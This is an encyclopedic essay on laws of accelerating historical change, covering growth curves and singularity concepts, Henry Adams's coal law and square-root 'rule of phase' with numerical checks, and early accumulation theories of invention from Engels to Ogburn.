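# Laws of accelerating historical change, from Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

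## What a law of accelerating change asserts

Laws of accelerating historical change are claims that history speeds up according to a rule that can be stated and projected forward. Writers have made such claims since the nineteenth century. The name comes from the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote of a "law of acceleration" in 1904. The best-known modern version is a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who predicted that machines more intelligent than people would soon end the human era. Between 1904 and 1993, the idea appeared in the sociology of invention, demography, studies of how science grows, and popular books about the strain of modern life.

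These writers meant different things by accelerating change. Some meant steady compounding, others meant a curve that cannot continue past a particular date, and others expected the acceleration to stop fairly soon. Much of their disagreement is about simple arithmetic.

### Three things "accelerating" can mean

The claim that change is accelerating may mean only that the amount of change per year is rising. A town's growth accelerates in this sense if it gains 100 people one year and 110 the next. A stronger claim is that the proportional growth rate is rising, for example from 2 per cent a year to 3 and then to 4. Many writers on history list major events and point out that the intervals between them shrink, without calculating either figure.

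One of these claims can hold while another fails, as world population shows. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by the geophysicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), gives the years in which the population passed each billion from one to six: 1804, 1927, 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999. The intervals of 123, 33, 14, 13 and 12 years keep shrinking, so the average number of people added per year keeps rising. But the growth rate fell from about 2.1 per cent a year between 3 and 4 billion to 1.7 per cent between 4 and 5 billion, and 1.5 per cent between 5 and 6 billion. Johansen and Sornette put its peak in 1970, and for the next three decades proportional growth slowed while the intervals went on shrinking.

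### Three curves

Exponential growth is growth by a constant proportion per unit of time. If N is the quantity and r the growth rate, then dN/dt = rN, and the solution is N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 20 years has a growth rate of about 3.5 per cent a year. It gains about 0.035 a year at the start, 0.07 at year 20 and 0.14 at year 40. The yearly gain keeps rising while the growth rate stays constant, so exponential growth is acceleration in the weak sense but not the strong one.

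Under plain exponential growth, the intervals between milestones can stay constant or shrink, depending on how the milestones are defined. If a quantity doubles every 20 years, milestones set at each doubling are always 20 years apart. Milestones set at equal increments get closer together, because the quantity takes 20 years to grow from 1 to 2, just under 12 to grow from 2 to 3, and a little over 8 to grow from 3 to 4.

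An exponential curve also has no special date. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) describes this as a symmetry under shifts in time. An observer at year 200 looks back on the same shape as an observer at year 20, with only the units changed. Both will find that most of the growth happened recently, and neither can infer from this that anything is about to happen. Exponential growth can also be slow. Yakovenko estimates that the human population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years, too slowly for anyone alive at the time to notice.

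Hyperbolic growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Its simplest equation is dN/dt = N²/C, with the solution N(t) = C/(t_s − t), where C is a constant and t_s is the date when the denominator reaches zero. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity. If C and t_s are both 40, the formula becomes 40/(40 − t), which starts at 1 and reaches 2 at year 20, 4 at year 30, 8 at year 35 and infinity at year 40. The value doubles when the denominator halves, so the doubling time is always half the time left. The growth rate is 1/(40 − t), which is 2.5 per cent a year at the start, 5 per cent at year 20 and 20 per cent at year 35. Beyond year 40 the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a stock of inventions.

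A doubling time quoted on its own is therefore a poor guide to the future unless the growth is known to be exponential. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) discusses this problem at some length. On one hyperbola plotted there, the doubling time is 540 years at the year 1000 and, by the halving rule, 490 years a century later.

The two kinds of growth differ in a single exponent. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes the general case as X′ = gX^φ, where X is knowledge, X′ is its rate of change and g is a constant. With φ equal to 1, the growth is exponential. With φ equal to 2, it is the hyperbola above, and any φ even slightly greater than 1 sends X to infinity at some finite date. That date can be very remote. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 3.5 per cent a year reaches infinity after some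 290 years if φ is 1.1, and after some 2,900 if φ is 1.01. Whether history has a terminal date can therefore depend on the second decimal place of φ, a number no historian can measure.

The logistic curve, or S-curve, adds a ceiling K. Its equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N nears K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. With the same start and the same r as the exponential, and a ceiling of 100, the yearly gain rises until N reaches 50, around year 133, and then falls. The proportional growth rate falls from the start, but for decades the decline is too slow to notice.

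| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 30 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 35 | 3.36 | 8 | 3.29 |
| 40 | 4 | infinite | 3.88 |
| 100 | 32 | no meaning | 24.4 |
| 200 | 1,024 | no meaning | 91.2 |

### Why early data rarely settle the matter

For the first 20 years the three columns differ by at most 6 per cent, and few estimates of anything in the distant past are that accurate. The hyperbola has separated from the others by year 30, ten years before it becomes infinite. The exponential and the logistic stay close for much longer, reaching 8 and 7.5 at year 60.

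Plotting the data helps distinguish these kinds of growth. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential is a straight line, while a hyperbola bends upwards and a logistic curve bends down. Yakovenko prefers to plot the inverse, 1/N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000, the inverse of world population follows such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the points rise above the line, so the plot does reveal the departure from hyperbolic growth, but only after it has happened. The end date is also uncertain. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data running to 1998 and found that all three captured the acceleration; when they let the date vary freely in a simple fit, it came out at 2078.

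Ceilings are even harder to estimate. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data carry plenty of information about the equation's growth term but almost none about its braking term, which has barely begun to act. They also construct S-curves in which the braking term has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point, curves with quite different ceilings coincide exactly, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish them.

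Assuming a ceiling just above the present level is as much an extrapolation as assuming none, and forecasts that do so have a poor record. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting programs flatten an S-curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and noisier data make this bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of the geologist M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and forecasts of an imminent peak kept accumulating. A July 2020 paper put the eventual total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, and by the following year the count was at least ten times that.

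Knowing the process that produces the curve does help. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, took five noisy readings before the midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The test was lenient because the range of ceilings they allowed, 0 to 2, was centred on the true value. Estimates from single trials were much less accurate than the averages.

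### Three meanings of "singularity"

The finite-time singularity is a feature of the hyperbolic formula, and hardly anyone thinks that the quantity itself becomes infinite. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, treats the singularity as the point at which quantitative extrapolation has to break down. Johansen and Sornette, who fit such formulas to data, call singularities "mathematical idealisations" and read them as signs of a coming change of regime.

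"Singularity" can also mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Recalling a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 of "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces this usage to black holes rather than to infinite values in equations. No light escapes from inside a black hole's event horizon, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. A singularity in this sense does not require any quantity to become infinite, and prediction could fail even if change were only exponential or not accelerating at all.

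The word "singularity" can also mean an event, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good described this event in 1965 without using the word. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a reprint of Vinge's 1993 essay, connects the event to the horizon by defining the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded".

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in use and found several of them in Vinge's essay alone. Both critics and enthusiasts have confused these meanings. Critics have shown that nothing physical can become infinite and concluded that no singularity can occur, but Good's and Vinge's claims don't require anything to become infinite. Enthusiasts have treated a hyperbola fitted to population as support for a forecast about machines, which it is not. Machines could overtake people without any acceleration. In one of Sandberg's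 models, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below and passes it on a particular day.

### Law or trend

Even if one of the three curves fits the past, it may not be a law. The philosopher Karl Popper made the distinction between laws and trends central to his attack on "historicism", his word for the belief that history follows laws of development from which one can prophesy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a law is universal in form, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history, such as the rise in population between 1700 and 2000. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. In 1957 Popper named technical progress as one of the trends that people had mistaken for laws. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself,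 which is not true of human society.

He had another argument that seems aimed at laws of invention. Nobody can know today, by scientific means, what people will discover only tomorrow, so nobody can predict a history that depends on those discoveries. This argument is weaker against a law of acceleration than it looks, because such a law predicts how much people will discover, and one can estimate next year's number of patents without knowing what is in them. It is stronger against predictions of what the discoveries will do.

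Popper's strictest demand, that a law must survive tests on new instances, would rule out every claim about human history as a whole, since there is only one such history. The philosopher Richard Hudelson replied in 1980 that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development cannot exist. Popper's advice on trends, reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, offers a more usable standard. He argues that a trend lasts only as long as its conditions last, so the investigator should try to imagine the conditions under which it would disappear. Marx's growing accumulation of means of production, for example, would hardly continue in a rapidly shrinking population. A regularity in history has some claim to be more than a trend if its proponent names the quantity that grows, gives a mechanism that makes it grow, and says when the growth would stop.

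A model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, which Heylighen summarises, does fairly well by this standard. The quantity is the number of people, N. The mechanism is a loop between N and the productivity of technology, T:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT

Here a, b and c are constants. Better technology raises the number of people the land can feed (bT), and a larger population with better technology invents more. Together the equations produce a hyperbola, though neither contains one, and it accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in population between 500 BC and 1962. Unlike a curve fitted to the same numbers, the equations show why the model then broke down. They assume that extra output leads to extra people, but from the 1960s families grew smaller.

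### Five positions

By 1993 writers on acceleration had taken five distinct positions, including these three. The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in 1922 that change compounds because inventors build each new thing from a growing stock of earlier ones. This view fits an exponential curve, on which no date stands out. Adams, in the first decade of the twentieth century, and the physicist Heinz von Foerster, in 1960, argued that acceleration runs to a finite date. Others thought change followed a logistic curve, with acceleration only a passing phase. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made that case for the growth of science in 1963.

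Ogburn also helped found a line of thought that depends less on the shape of the curve. He called the delay between a material change and the adjustment of institutions and customs to it "cultural lag", and in 1970 the journalist Alvin Toffler called the distress that too much change causes people "future shock". Change can outrun adaptation on any of the three curves, because the yearly amount of change only has to rise while people's capacity to absorb it stays roughly the same. Good in 1965 and Vinge in 1993 put the break at the arrival of machines able to design better machines. Their argument does not strictly need a curve through past centuries, although Vinge opened his essay with the acceleration of technology.

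## Henry Adams: from doubling coal power to a date for the limit of thought

Henry Adams (1838–1918), the grandson of one American president and great-grandson of another, wrote a long history of the Jefferson and Madison administrations before he turned to the speed of historical change. In 1904 he stated a law by which the power at society's disposal doubles about every ten years. By January 1909 he had a second rule, from which he calculated that human thought might reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He meant the second rule to supplement the first, but the two use different arithmetic and only the second includes a date.

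### The coal law of 1904

Adams gives the law its own chapter near the end of *The Education of Henry Adams*, a third-person memoir that he printed privately in 1907 and that was published in 1918, after his death. In the chapter before it, he proposes a mechanism, which Young (2001), in *Henry Adams*, describes as two forces, man and nature, acting on each other without end. People absorb natural forces as they absorb food. Each force they master widens the mind's range, which exposes them to more forces.

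Adams used coal to measure this. He remarked that nineteenth-century society had "agreed in measuring its progress by the coal-output", a line quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Coal Age* (2025). He stated the law itself in a passage that J. Storrs Hall reprints in *Running on Empty* (2021), writing that world coal output doubled every ten years from 1840 to 1900 "in the form of utilized power". He meant that the work people got out of coal doubled each decade, not the tonnage, and he reckoned that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840.

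Adams also applied the rule backward. In 1905 anyone could buy passage on an ocean steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and he halved that figure for every ten years back to 1835 to get 234 horsepower. The arithmetic is right (seven halvings divide by 128). He called the result accurate enough for his purposes, but he named no ship from 1835 to compare it with.

Adams projected the law forward and said that, at the rate of progress since 1800, any American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to "control unlimited power". This doesn't follow, because ten more doublings multiply power by 1,024, which is large but finite. He seems to have taken "unlimited" from physics instead. Helen Thompson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, writes that the electric generators at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 had already set Adams thinking of "infinite costless energy within a generation".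 Radium, discovered in 1898, then persuaded him that force was inexhaustible.

According to Young, Adams complained that two generations had followed John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, in expecting a stationary period after the explosion of new power. Adams replied that a law of acceleration "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man". He named a quantity and offered a mechanism, but he refused to say when the growth would stop. The only limit he allowed for was the human mind. It had kept up with the forces around it for thousands of years, he wrote, and nothing proved that it would now fail, but it "would need to jump".

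### Checking the doublings

Six doublings between 1840 and 1900 make a factor of 64. If better engines supplied a factor of three or four, coal consumption must have grown between 16 and 21 times. Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000* puts world coal consumption at the equivalent of 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 and 480 million in 1900, a factor of 17. With Adams's range for the engines, utilized power then grew between 51 and 69 times and doubled every 9.8 to 10.6 years. This matches his ten-year doubling very well, given that he was "speaking roughly". The 1840 figure is one of the weaker ones, because some British coal exports of the time do not appear among other countries' imports. The check also covers only the tonnage, since the gain in efficiency is Adams's own figure.

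The same statistics show the growth by decade, both for coal alone and for all energy, including wood, which most of the world still burned.

| Decade | Growth in coal | Growth in all energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1840–50 | 61% | 12% |
| 1850–60 | 82% | 12% |
| 1860–70 | 60% | 12% |
| 1870–80 | 58% | 20% |
| 1880–90 | 49% | 21% |
| 1890–1900 | 55% | 24% |
| 1900–10 | 52% | 28% |
| 1910–20 | −3% | 1% |
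| 1920–30 | 15% | 17% |

Coal output grew exponentially, or slightly slower towards the end. It accelerated only in the sense that the yearly additions kept rising. The percentage growth rate did not rise in the decades Adams wrote about, and the coal figures do not imply a terminal date.

In the column for all energy, the growth rate did rise, from about 1.1 per cent a year in the 1840s to 2.5 per cent in the 1900s. This is acceleration in the strong sense, but coal's growing share of the total can explain it without a law of history. Coal made up about 6 per cent of the world's energy in 1840 and 44 per cent in 1900. When one part of a total grows faster than the rest, the total's growth rate rises as that part's share increases, but it never exceeds the faster part's own rate. Total energy use rose only two and a half times over Adams's sixty years. His factor of 64 reflects steam engines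 replacing muscle and firewood at least as much as people commanding more force.

The law fits the years after 1900 badly. Coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric and nuclear power together grew about sixteenfold between 1900 and 2000. To reach the 1,024-fold increase that the law requires, people would have had to get 64 times as much work from each unit of fuel. Adams thought that engines turned 10 or 15 per cent of coal's heat into mechanical energy. Efficiency cannot exceed 100 per cent, so better engines could have multiplied the work from each unit by at most seven to ten.

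The trend still has defenders. *Running on Empty* describes a "Henry Adams Curve" of about 7 per cent growth a year in usable energy, which Hall traces back 300 years and divides into 3 per cent from population, 2 per cent from efficiency and 2 per cent from energy used per head. Energy growing at 7 per cent a year does double in about ten years. The numbers are American, however, and world population grew by only 1 per cent a year from 1800 to 2000. Even in the United States, energy use per head matched the curve only until the 1970s and then went flat. Hall thinks the technology would have allowed it to keep rising. If so, the curve depended on conditions that people could change, and it was a trend in Popper's sense rather than a law.

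### The rule of phase

Adams was thinking about an end point before he had a rule for calculating one. Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, quotes a letter of March 1900 in which Adams divided the nineteenth century at 1830, 1860 and 1890 and wrote that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". Those dates are equally spaced, so he could not have derived the infinity from them. In November he moved the divisions to 1840, 1870 and 1900, and predicted that the period from 1900 to 1930 would break its neck if it tried to keep up the speed.

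Adams was not the only writer of his time to treat society as a moving body. In *History, Science, and Metaphor*, Hatch surveyed popular magazines of 1893 and 1900 and found that most writers treated electricity as one more convenience. But he also found a June 1900 article by the inventor Nikola Tesla, who described mankind as a mass urged on by a force, with an energy equal to half its mass times the square of a velocity that nobody could yet compute. Tesla concluded that people should eat well, keep the peace and work, while Adams started from much the same physics and wanted to put dates on historical change.

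He set about finding them in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he signed on 1 January 1909. The *American Historical Review* turned it down, and his brother Brooks printed it ten years later in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to Josiah Willard Gibbs, a mathematical physicist at Yale, who in the 1870s worked out when different states of a substance can exist side by side. Gibbs's rule is

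F = C − P + 2

where C is the number of independent components, P is the number of phases present, and F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that an experimenter can vary without losing a phase. For pure water C is 1. If only liquid is present, F is 2, and both temperature and pressure can vary. If ice, liquid and vapour are all present, F is 0, and the three can coexist at only one temperature and one pressure.

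Gibbs's rule does not involve time, speeds or squares. Adams conceded that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History". He took from it the picture of a substance that stays in one state while conditions change, then turns into another at a critical point. Hatch argues that this picture suited Adams because he had long doubted that species or societies change smoothly.

Adams then built his own rule, roughly as follows. He treated human thought as a substance that flows like a current. He replaced pressure with attraction, meaning the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration, but kept volume. A change of phase became a change in the direction of thought. He cited as a precedent the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had taught from about 1830 that the mind passes through theological, metaphysical and scientific ("positive") stages. Adams kept the idea of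 stages but dropped Comte's divisions.

Adams needed one change of direction that nobody disputed, and he chose the scientific revolution. Thought had changed direction somewhere between 1500 and 1700, as the Church recognised when it condemned Galileo in 1633, so he started a Mechanical Phase at 1600 and ended it, provisionally, at 1900. He put everything earlier into a single Religious Phase. He didn't count even the move from many gods to one as a break, because people still worshipped an unseen power and had only concentrated it.

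Adams next gave the phases a rate, and here his argument goes wrong. Coal made the acceleration measurable in the nineteenth century, and he wrote that its curve suggested "the old, familiar law of squares". He then assumed the same law for the whole 300 years. Within three pages he also spoke of inverse squares and of "geometrical progression" as though these were all the same, but they are very different. A geometrical progression that starts at 2 and doubles runs 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. If each term is the square of the one before, the series runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The coal figures support only the doubling.

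Adams tried gravity first, comparing society to the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun, swung round it in a few hours and flew off again. He decided that the comet gathered speed too slowly. Society's force, he wrote, had "doubled ten times over" between 1800 and 1900 by any scientific standard, including horsepower and calories, whereas the comet merely doubled or trebled its movement. He was wrong about calories. The energy in the coal the world burned grew about 69 times over that century, but the energy in all its fuels grew 3.6 times, not much more than trebling.

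So he turned to electricity, imagining nature as an infinitely powerful dynamo that induces a current of thought "according to the usual electric law of squares". From this he took the rule that the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. Young calls the square root in the later calculation a mystery and guesses that it came from Gibbs, but Adams himself traced it to this electrical analogy. As an example, he assigned the phases values of 6, 36 and 1,296. The twentieth century would then get 1,296 squared, or 1,679,616, which Adams treated as equivalent to a line running straight to infinity.

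Adams reasoned that if each phase moved at the square of the previous one's speed, it should last only the square root of the time. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years. The next phase, which he named Electric, would last the square root of 300, which he gave as about seventeen and a half years (it is 17.3), and would end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists then thought filled space, would last about four more years and bring thought to its limit in 1921. "It may well be!" he added. If the Mechanical Phase went on for another hundred years, the next two phases would last 20 and about 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit around 2025.

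Adams described two possible outcomes at that date. The current of thought might stop flowing and leave an indefinitely long stationary period, "such as John Stuart Mill foresaw". Or people might go on to control "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with results as surprising as the change from water to vapour. Because Adams's rule is equally compatible with both outcomes, it gives very little indication of what would happen at the date it predicts. Adams had teased Mill's followers five years earlier, and the molecular biologist Gunther Stent took up the idea of a stationary period sixty years later.

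### Testing the square root

The simplest objection is that the square root of a length of time is not a length of time. Adams got 17 because he measured in years. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which would be 60 months, or five years. The choice of unit changes both the past and the future that his rule calculates from the same 300 years.

| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of thought |
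|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 33 million years | 11 months | 18 days | December 1900 |
| Month | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Year | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decade | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Century | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |
| Millennium | 90 years | 548 years | 740 years | 3188 |

Adams's square-root rule makes history slow down if time is measured in millennia. A 300-year phase is then 0.3 millennia long, and the square root of a number below 1 is larger than the number, so each phase lasts longer than the one before.

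One can repair the rule by writing the length of the next phase as √(τT), where T is the length of the present phase and τ is a fixed time. Adams implicitly set τ at one year. To defend 1921, he would have needed a reason why the Earth's orbital period should govern the progress of thought, and he didn't offer one.

The rule also gives no end date. Repeatedly taking square roots gives phases of 300, 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years, approaching but never falling below one year. Their total therefore grows without limit, and after the 1920s history would go on changing phase about once a year for ever. A finite date requires intervals that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do. Adams would have got one by using a fixed ratio, and it would have been the same in every unit of time. His Religious Phase is 300 times as long as his Mechanical Phase.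 If each later phase were also 1/300 as long as the one before, the next three would last one year, 29 hours and six minutes, and all the phases would be over early in 1901, which is hardly a better answer.

Adams's calculation put the limit of thought in 1921 because he stopped after the ether phase and treated pure thought as the limit. Earlier in the essay he had ranked seven kinds of substance: solid, fluid, vapour, electricity, ether, space and "hyper-space", by which he meant pure mathematics. He declared that nothing finer than hyper-space could be conceived. If he had given space and hyper-space their own phases, they would have lasted about two years and a year and a half, and the limit would have moved to 1925.

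The 300-year length of the Mechanical Phase has little effect on the forecast. If the phase started in 1500, thought reaches its limit in 1924, and if it started in 1700, in 1918. The forecast depends almost entirely on when the phase ends, because the two remaining phases add only 18 to 25 years to that date for any start in that range. Adams was in effect predicting that thought would reach its limit about two decades after mechanical thinking gave way to electrical thinking, and he was unsure when that had happened. A physicist, he wrote, might well say 1870, when the dynamo came into use. Adams did not work out that case, which puts the limit of thought in 1890, nineteen years before he was writing.

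Applied backward, Adams's rule appears to work for the religious phase but fails for the one before it. The rule gives the religious phase 90,000 years, and Adams noted that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. The earlier phase, of animal instinct, would have lasted 90,000 squared, or 8.1 billion, years. That is far longer than the hundred million years or so that Adams allowed for the entire geological record, and longer than the Earth has existed, which is about 4.5 billion years.

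### Coal as waste

A year later, Adams described coal, which he had used in 1904 to measure progress, as an example of waste. *A Letter to American Teachers of History*, which he printed and sent to historians in 1910, draws on the second law of thermodynamics, usually linked with the physicist Lord Kelvin. Under this law, the energy available to do work in any isolated system runs down and does not recover. Adams wanted historians to face the possibility that this might be true of societies too. In a passage quoted by Pseudopodium (2022), he imagined physicists complaining that man burns the heat of "a thousand million tons of coal" every year to get 10 or 15 per cent of it as mechanical energy, and then wastes that. The tonnage is about right for 1910.

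The two views of coal are more compatible than the change of mood suggests. The 1904 law describes how much power people use each year, and dissipation concerns the stock they draw it from. The stock runs out sooner if use grows faster. A coalfield that would last a thousand years at a steady rate of burning would last only about 82 if burning grew as fast as it did between 1840 and 1900. Dissipation therefore adds a condition, missing from the 1904 law, under which the acceleration must stop.

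It can't support 1921 as the date for the limit of thought, though, because Kelvin's estimates, which Adams adopted, left living things some twenty million years. The estimates were also wrong. According to Pseudopodium, Kelvin treated the sun and the Earth as fires using up their fuel, knew nothing of nuclear fusion or of the heat from radioactivity, and dismissed objections from geologists and from his own former assistant, John Perry. Adams had reason to notice the error, since in 1904 he had cited the radioactive element radium as proof that force would never run out.

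The best reply came from Adams's old friend William James, the philosopher and psychologist, who was dying when he wrote it. Young prints the letter. James accepted the second law but called it "wholly irrelevant" to history, except that it sets an end to it. He argued that the amount of energy an event uses does not measure its worth. A dinosaur's brain may have exchanged as much energy as a man's, but no dinosaur described Chartres Cathedral. James also wrote that nothing in physics rules out that the second-to-last state might be the millennium, by which he meant the reign of happiness.

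### Science, figure or joke

Critics have disagreed for decades about how seriously to take these ideas, and Adams encouraged the doubt. He told friends that the fun of the *Letter* was that his colleagues could not understand it, and admitted that he would hardly have seen the joke himself if he "were not its author". He also passed it off as an attack on socialism. Young believes neither excuse, and observes that a joke that has to be explained to close friends is not much of a joke. Both excuses concern the *Letter*, not the essay that gives the dates.

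Henry's brother Brooks Adams, who introduced *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, wrote that Henry dearly loved a paradox and that he was never sure how much Henry believed his own. But he insisted that Henry was intensely serious about his philosophy in these later years. Henry's conduct partly supports this. He offered the essay to the main journal of his profession, which suggests that it wasn't a private joke, though it could still have been a hoax.

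Some critics who take Adams at his word have been harsh. Yvor Winters found a "childish mentality" in nearly all of his books, and the literary historian Robert Spiller accused him of inventing an arbitrary cosmology. Campbell, in *Academic Criticism on Henry Adams*, defends him as a man who followed the best science of his day, and points out that Spiller himself conceded that the physics of 1910 dictated the choice of the second law. This is a fair defence of the *Letter*, but it doesn't justify the square root, which no physicist of the day had proposed. Higginson and Smith (2001), in *Consuming energies*, find a more practical side to his physics, in that he and Brooks used Kelvin's ideas about energy to explain why the United States was becoming the strongest economic power on earth.

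Burich objects to the picture of Adams as a determinist, which he traces to a 1952 book by William Jordy. He thinks Adams saw that the old mechanical view of the universe was breaking down, and used phases to say that history jumps, so that what follows a critical point does not depend on what came before it. This reading fits the letters of 1900 and the remark that the mind would need to jump. It is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because getting 1917 from the square root of the years since 1600 assumes that the future depends on the past.

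J. C. Levenson, who wrote a study of Adams that Young admires, offered a reading in between, advising readers to forget the chemistry and keep the analogy. Young agrees that the dates are nonsense if taken literally, but finds it plausible that the periods of history are getting much shorter. The wording of the essay favours something like this. Adams said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", attributed most of the steps to an imaginary physicist, and invited real physicists to replace his values with better ones. He probably believed in the acceleration and the sudden breaks but was not firmly committed to the dates. Yet his numbers cannot support the claim that the periods are shortening, because he picked the boundary at 1600 and calculated the lengths of the other phases from it rather than finding them in the historical record.

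James had a deeper complaint, which applies to the coal law too. After reading the *Education*, he told Adams that he did not share his way of treating history as "the determination of a curve by points". Miller (2000) sets this remark beside Adams's self-mocking answer that he was "the champion failer of all". James thought that such a curve could describe only what was already over. If the future brings anything new, the line through the old points will miss it. Oil is a good example. Thompson notes in Engelsberg Ideas that Adams was so taken with electricity that he overlooked the navies' change from coal to oil during his last years. In 1900 the world got about a twentieth as much energy from oil as from coal. By 1970 it got more than one and a half times as much, and nobody measured progress by coal output any more.

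## The view that change compounds because inventions accumulate

The accumulation thesis holds that people make new things by combining things they already know how to make, so a larger stock of inventions gives them more to combine and grows faster. Adams tied his law to coal, and it failed once people turned to other fuels. The accumulation thesis does not depend on any one material. The arrival of oil is consistent with it, because the new fuel added to the stock and engineers still know how to burn coal.

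This view is older than Adams's law. Most writers who reached it compared progress to a geometric series or compound interest, but few of them counted anything.

### Engels, Morgan and Korzybski

Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's collaborator, was 23 when he used the idea against the economist Thomas Malthus. Malthus had argued that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while the produce of the land grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so population always presses against the food supply. Engels (1844) replied in *Outlines of a Critique* that Malthus had left out science. He argued that population grows in proportion to the size of the last generation, and science in proportion to "the knowledge bequeathed to it", so science too advances geometrically. As evidence, he cited how much farming owed to the chemists Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig. But two geometric series can still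 diverge, so whether food keeps up with population depends on their ratios, and Engels claimed only that science grows "at least as much as population".

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan looked at a much longer period. In *Ancient Society* (1877), he divided the human past into savagery, barbarism and civilization, and listed what people had added in each, from fire and the bow to the telegraph. He did not add up the lists, but he called the ratio of progress "not rigorously but essentially geometrical", reasoning that every item of knowledge helped people gain more.

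Morgan then assumed 100,000 years of human existence and gave 60,000 to savagery, 35,000 to barbarism and 5,000 to civilization. He derived these shrinking periods from the theory of geometric progress, so they cannot also serve as evidence of acceleration. The remains of ancient tools gave him some independent support, since he thought they showed the same graduated scale.

Morgan also claimed that progress was slowest in savagery, the first period, yet that its relative amount may have been greatest there. Both claims hold under plain exponential growth, though they seem to conflict. Suppose the stock of knowledge starts at 1 and doubles every 10,000 years. It reaches 64 at the end of savagery, 724 at the end of barbarism and 1,024 today. The stock grew 64-fold during savagery and only 1.4-fold during civilization, but it gained about one unit per thousand years during savagery and 60 during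 civilization. Morgan's law therefore leaves the modern age with a rather modest share of the achievement. He accepted this, and thought the works of barbarism might outweigh everything people had done since.

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who had moved to the United States, put the idea into a formula in *Manhood of Humanity* (1921). He called people "time-binders", meaning that each generation can begin where the last one stopped. If P is the starting level of progress, R the ratio between one generation and the next, and T the number of generations, progress reaches PR^T. He did not measure P or R. The formula avoids the fault in Adams's square root because its forecast does not depend on the unit of time. Doubling every 30-year generation, for example, is the same growth as 2.3 per cent a year. Korzybski thought that ethics and law had advanced far more slowly than technology, and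 he blamed the First World War on the gap.

### Ogburn's compound interest

William Ogburn stated the thesis most fully in *Social Change* (1922). He opposed explaining a people's progress by their inborn ability. Skeletons from the last ice age look much like those of modern people, he argued, while tools have changed beyond recognition, so the cause must lie in what people had to invent with. He also rejected necessity as the cause, because early people needed a steady food supply and a way to stop babies dying more urgently than his contemporaries did, yet that need did not produce the inventions. He concluded that the existing culture, rather than necessity, is the mother of invention.

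His best evidence was a list, compiled with Dorothy Thomas, of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. If one inventor's death would hardly have delayed the result, then the result depended heavily on accumulated earlier work. Some entries are less persuasive, since the list includes Archimedes and Simon Stevin as duplicate discoverers of the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived some eighteen centuries apart.

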